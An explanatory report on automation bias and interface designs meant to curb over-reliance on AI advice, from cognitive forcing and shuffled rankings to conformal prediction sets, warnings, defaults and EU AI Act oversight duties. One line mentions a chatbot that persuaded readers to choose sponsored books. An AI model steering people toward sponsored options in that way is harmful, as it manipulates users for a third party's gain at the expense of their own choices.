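Cognitive forcing adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion, such as making people decide first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms in an experiment with 199 people. In one, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

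People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A shop that loses customers by annoying them therefore has little reason to adopt such a design, even if it would help them choose better. Cognitive forcing also had a larger benefit for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may do least for those most inclined to accept whatever the system suggests.

All of these experiments tested advice on one question at a time, but a traveller can't sensibly evaluate fifty hotels before seeing the site's ranking. A booking site could instead ask travellers what matters to them, such as the distance to the station or free cancellation, before it shows any hotels. Travellers would have to fill in a short form, but they would then have a standard to judge the Alder by. This idea is reasonable to test, but the results for trainee teachers don't show that it would work.

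### Changing the order

The mildest change to a ranked list is to randomise the order of options that the system considers equally good. Suppose the Alder and the Birch each get clicks from 40% of the travellers who look at them, and that everyone looks at the first option but only 60% look at the second. If the Alder always comes first, it gets 40 clicks from every 100 travellers and the Birch gets 24. If the site randomises the order for each visitor, each averages 32.

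Travellers lose nothing here, because the total is 64 clicks either way. The hotels are treated equally, and neither can hold first place just because it started there. The site also learns how much attention each position gets, which it needs to correct its click data. But travellers look no further down the list than before, so this change makes the position effect fairer, not smaller. The site also has to decide what counts as a tie. If it treats 4.7 and 4.5 stars as equal, it ignores a difference that some travellers care about.

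For fingerprint work, Dror and others have proposed shuffling the whole list of candidates and hiding the scores, so that examiners have no reason to expect the match in any particular place. Shuffling adds comparisons if examiners can stop when they find the match, but not if they must check every candidate. Suppose the true match is first in 90% of lists of 20, and equally likely to be in any of the other places in the rest. An examiner who stops at the match makes an average of 2 comparisons if the list is ranked and 10.5 if it is shuffled.

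Nobody seems to have directly tested the proposal to shuffle the list. Shuffling would probably not help examiners find more matches, since they missed about as many at the top of the list as at the bottom. It might prevent some false identifications near the top, but only if those errors come from trust in the ranking rather than from the similarity of the prints.

### Grids in place of columns

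A designer can also keep the order but make it harder to see. In *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, Kammerer and Gerjets (2014) asked 80 students in Germany to research two treatments for Bechterew's disease, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. For each treatment, the students had four minutes and a page of nine search results from sources such as health authorities, companies and forums. A separate group of students had ranked the results by how trustworthy they looked.

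Half of the participants saw an ordinary list, and half saw a three-by-three grid. Within each half, some got the most trustworthy results first and the others got them last. The table gives averages per student, with the opened results averaged over the two pages.

| Layout and order | Results looked at before the first click | Of the three most trustworthy results, number opened | Arguments listed from those sources |
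|---|---|---|---|
| List, best first | 2.85 | 2.53 | 5.85 |
| List, best last | 5.33 | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Grid, best first | 4.48 | 2.35 | 5.55 |
| Grid, best last | 5.45 | 2.28 | 5.40 |

Students chose one fewer of the three best sources when the list was reversed, while reversing the grid made almost no difference. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the contrast between the layouts is too large to be chance. Reversing the grid may have had some effect, but probably no more than about 0.4 sources. The evidence that the grid helped students collect better arguments is weaker. They lost 1.85 arguments when the list was reversed and 0.15 when the grid was, but this difference could be due to chance.

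Kammerer and Gerjets suggest that position mattered less in the grid because it was unclear where the ranking began or whether there was one. Most students using the grid looked around it without following the rows or columns.

When the order is good, a grid hides useful information. With the best results first, students looked at about 1.6 more results before their first click in the grid than in the list, but opened no more of the trustworthy ones. Kammerer and Gerjets acknowledge that the grid's benefit might shrink if people knew how it was ordered, and advise search engines not to tell them. This advice is uncomfortable because a site that followed it would be less open about its ranking so that people would rely on the ranking less.

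A larger grid may bring the position effect back, since people have to scroll to see the lower rows. Grids also don't remove the effect for software agents. The three AI models that shopped from a page with two rows of products all favoured the top row.

### Changing how scores look

Position is only one cue on a page, and a designer can change how scores are displayed without changing the order. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, tested seven ways of showing a predicted rating. People rated jokes after seeing predictions that the researchers had secretly raised or lowered by one star. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were, relative to the system's actual predictions, after a raised prediction than after a lowered one.

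| Display | Gap in stars |
|---|---|
| Binary (only two possible values) | 0.45 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Precise number | 0.80 |

The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so ratings moved by about 0.22 stars for each star of difference in the prediction with the binary display, and 0.40 with the precise number. None of the seven displays removed the bias. Only the binary display and the vague graphic produced measurably less bias than the precise number, so the exact order in the table is not reliable.

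Vagueness itself made no detectable difference, so replacing "4.7" with a range or a rounded figure probably won't help much. Graphics had an advantage over numbers in this experiment but not in a second one, where people gave their own ratings either as numbers or on a graphical scale. There, the bias was larger when the prediction and the answer used the same format, with an average gap of about 0.75 stars, compared with 0.52 when the formats differed.

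A site can easily apply this result by collecting guests' ratings in a different form from the scores it displays. Better still, it could hide the score on the page where guests submit their ratings, since they no longer need it to choose a hotel. Hiding or simplifying scores while travellers are still choosing has more drawbacks. A binary display can't show that one hotel is far ahead of another, and a traveller who sees only the order may overestimate a tiny difference. These experiments measured what people said about jokes, so they don't show that a graphic would lead to better bookings.

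### Sets with a stated chance of including the answer

A system can also show a set of possible answers without marking one as the best. One method, conformal prediction, produces a set that contains the right answer with a stated probability, such as 90%. The set is larger when the system is less certain.

To build a set of possible diagnoses, the designer starts with past cases that the model has not trained on and whose answers are known. For each case, the designer calculates

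s = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right answer

For each past case, s is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis, so a high s means that this probability was low. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the designer sorts the values of s in ascending order and takes the 90th as the limit, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. For a new patient, the system includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than this limit.

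Suppose a system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient whose possible diagnoses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, it lists two. For a patient with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 16% and 4%, it lists four. If the system shows each list in random order and without probabilities, the physician can't tell which diagnosis it rated most likely.

The 90% is an average over patients like those in the past cases. The rate can be much lower for an unusual group of patients, and the 90% may not hold at all if the system moves to a hospital with different patients. The physician also loses information, since a diagnosis with a 70% chance looks no better than one with 20%. And if the right diagnosis is outside the set, the set may make the physician more likely to miss it, which is an omission error.

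Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets, which vary in size, than with fixed-size sets that had the same chance of containing the answer. People seem to have learned something useful about the system's uncertainty from the varying size. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested prediction sets with 2,751 people, who did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose something else.

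The second result suggests that more freedom to override a system is not always better, because people who chose an option outside the set were apparently wrong more often than the system was. But this result applies to sets that usually contained the answer, and neither experiment isolated the effect of removing the order. The method also needs past cases with a known right answer, so it suits diagnosis better than hotel booking, where there is no single right choice.

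### Warnings, reminders and more detail

Adding a sentence to the page is easier than redesigning it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two messages urging people to check an AI's assessments as they used its dashboard to pick five of ten job applicants. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the assessments was essential. Another read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the AI's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. This appears to be the same experiment that Malin and colleagues analysed.

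The warning about errors led people to open more pages of detailed information in the first task, an average of 15.2 compared with 8.3 in the control group. The published averages suggest that they also moved through the material faster, spending about 230 seconds in total on applicants' individual pages while the control group spent about 310. In the second task, the two groups' total times were nearly equal.

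The warned participants did not choose measurably better applicants either. Both groups got more than four of the five right on average in each task. The tasks may have been too easy to show an improvement, and the sample was small. But the warned participants rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 for the unwarned group. A warning that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm, particularly if an employer treats their confidence as evidence of proper oversight.

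Reminding participants of their responsibility had no significant effect on their checking or choices, although they reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which accountability helped when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer only for the result. They also describe flight simulations in which people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Professional pilots showed no such effect, so the evidence on accountability is mixed.

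Letting people see a system fail may work better than giving them a written warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite several experiments on process control, such as monitoring a simulated plant, in which trainees saw the system make mistakes and later relied on it less. They suggest that employers could deliberately plant errors in hiring software and point out the ones that recruiters overlook. This would keep recruiters alert, but the software would have to reveal each planted error before it affected a real applicant. It could also teach recruiters to distrust good assessments, which an experiment would not detect if it measured only how much people checked.

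The same experiment varied how much the dashboard condensed the AI's assessments. Half of the participants saw one percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. In the first task, participants with separate ratings spent 181 seconds on the overview page, compared with 106 seconds for those with one percentage. They did not check more elsewhere or choose significantly better applicants. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend less condensed data, which goes beyond their results. The separate ratings also came from the AI, so they gave people more of its assessments to read but no independent evidence to check them against.

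### Explanations

Designers often add explanations, hoping people will notice when the system's reasoning is bad. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They excluded conference proceedings, where much of the research on explanations appears, so their review may not represent the field well.

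In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Explanations can work like sales talk, as they did when a chatbot persuaded readers to choose sponsored books.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people looked for a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A larger payment for right answers also reduced it, unlike the small bonus in the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues.

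A designer can therefore judge an explanation by how much work it saves someone who wants to check the recommendation. "Recommended because it suits your tastes" gives the traveller nothing to check. "Twelve minutes from the station and $20 more than the Birch" gives two facts that the traveller can confirm with a map and the price list. Those facts may lead the traveller to reject the recommendation, so a site that wants to sell the Alder has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

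### Designs that make it worse

Any feature that makes accepting a suggestion easier than rejecting it is likely to increase automation bias. Preselection is the plainest example, because a person who does nothing accepts the system's choice. Research outside AI shows that defaults can have a strong effect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked Americans online to imagine deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default.

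Organ donation is a personal decision, and people may have taken the default as a hint about what is normal, so the figures can't be used to predict how many travellers would keep a preselected hotel. But they suggest a simple alternative, leaving every option unselected and requiring a click. This adds little work to one booking but more for a recruiter processing hundreds of applications.

A single badge can also strengthen the effect, as it did on the website for freelancers. But in the Medicare trial, marking three plans had no clear effect on how many people chose one of them. These results don't show that designers should mark several options, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else and neither compared one badge with several. Marking every option that meets a published standard at least avoids implying that one is best when several are nearly equal.

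Prominence may matter in professional tools too. Kupfer and colleagues cite a review of clinical decision software that found a dominant position on the screen affected how far people followed a recommendation. Among physicians diagnosing skin diseases, the order of the response buttons changed what they did with the AI's suggestion.

Laborious correction can discourage people from rejecting a suggestion they have begun to doubt. In the annotation experiment, people were less willing to reject the AI's figure when they had to supply a corrected one. Designers could reduce this problem by letting people mark a suggestion as wrong and correct it later, or pass it to a colleague. The delay leaves someone else with the work, though, and some errors may never get corrected.

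Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti found that people place more undue trust in a system when its output is harder to verify. The hiring dashboard, for instance, showed evidence of the planted errors only on individual applicants' pages. Showing each applicant's degree beside the job's requirement on the overview would have taken up space and wouldn't have revealed every kind of error, but it would have made some of the planted ones visible at a glance.

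### When a remedy costs more than it saves

Suppose people accept a system's correct advice 95% of the time and reach the right answer 30% of the time when its advice is wrong. A new design makes them more sceptical. They now accept correct advice 88% of the time, but get 60% of answers right when the advice is wrong. Assume that anyone who rejects correct advice gives a wrong answer. If the system is right with probability p, overall accuracy is

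old design: 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)

new design: 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

| System's accuracy | Old design | New design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 76.8% | +7.8 points |
| 80% | 82.0% | 82.4% | +0.4 points |
| 90% | 88.5% | 85.2% | −3.3 points |

Whether the same design helps depends on how accurate the system is. It gains 30 points when the advice is wrong and loses 7 when the advice is correct. If p is the share of advice that is correct, the gains and losses balance when 30(1 − p) = 7p, so p = 30/37, or about 81%. The design helps below that accuracy and harms above it. In general, the break-even accuracy is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

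Researchers who reported only how people handled wrong advice would find that the design doubled the share of right answers, from 30% to 60%, however accurate the system was. They would miss the harm the design does at some levels of accuracy. A designer therefore needs results for both right and wrong advice, and a good estimate of how often the real system is wrong.

Yan's experiment measured both the gain and the loss, but not precisely enough to show which is larger overall. The raw percentages show a gain of 16.2 points and a loss of 1.0, so judging first would help overall unless the AI was right more than 94% of the time. After adjustment for participants' scores on earlier questions, the loss is about 4.5 points and the break-even accuracy falls to about 78%. If the loss is as large as the confidence interval allows, the break-even accuracy is about 57%. It is therefore unclear whether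 judging first would help with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the 30-point gain counts as 90 and the break-even accuracy rises from 81% to about 93%. That weighting may be justified when the mistake is a false fingerprint identification, but not when it is a slightly worse hotel.

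If the new design also adds 30 seconds to each decision, 100 decisions take 50 minutes longer. In that time, people get 7.8 more answers right when the system is right 60% of the time, but only 0.4 more when it is right 80% of the time. Each additional right answer therefore takes a little over six extra minutes in the first case and about two extra hours in the second.

A designer may be able to avoid much of the loss by slowing people down only when the system is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the system that is right 90% of the time can identify the fifth of its cases that are hard, where it is right 60% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the others. Using the new design only for the hard cases raises overall accuracy from 88.5% to 90.1%, whereas using it for every case lowers accuracy to 85.2%.

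Selective checks, which add an extra step only when the system is unreliable, require the system to detect those cases. People may also take the absence of the extra step as a sign that nothing is wrong and check the other cases even less. The example assumes that people respond to wrong advice equally well in hard and easy cases, which an experiment would have to confirm. Even so, selective checks look more promising than making every user of a good system more suspicious all the time.

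### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Examples in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery, but not hotel rankings.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also enable overseers to stay aware that people may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. These duties apply "as appropriate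 and proportionate".

Awareness is a modest aim, and a provider could try to meet it with a warning like the one Kupfer and colleagues tested, which made people more aware of errors but didn't measurably improve their choices. The clause doesn't limit how often people may follow wrong advice or require a provider to measure how often they do. The broader duty to make effective oversight possible could require more, such as letting a recruiter see the evidence behind a ranking and easily reject the ranking. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much more it requires.

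For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so adding a second person doesn't guarantee less bias. Separate verification may help because two people who judge alone can't defer to each other, though both may still defer to the same score. The requirement doesn't apply to police, border, migration and asylum work where EU or national law deems it disproportionate.

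None of this applies yet, because lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in the second.

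According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, including recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that providers can use to show compliance, the one on quality management. The others were still in development, so providers did not yet have an official standard for how an interface should keep people aware of automation bias.
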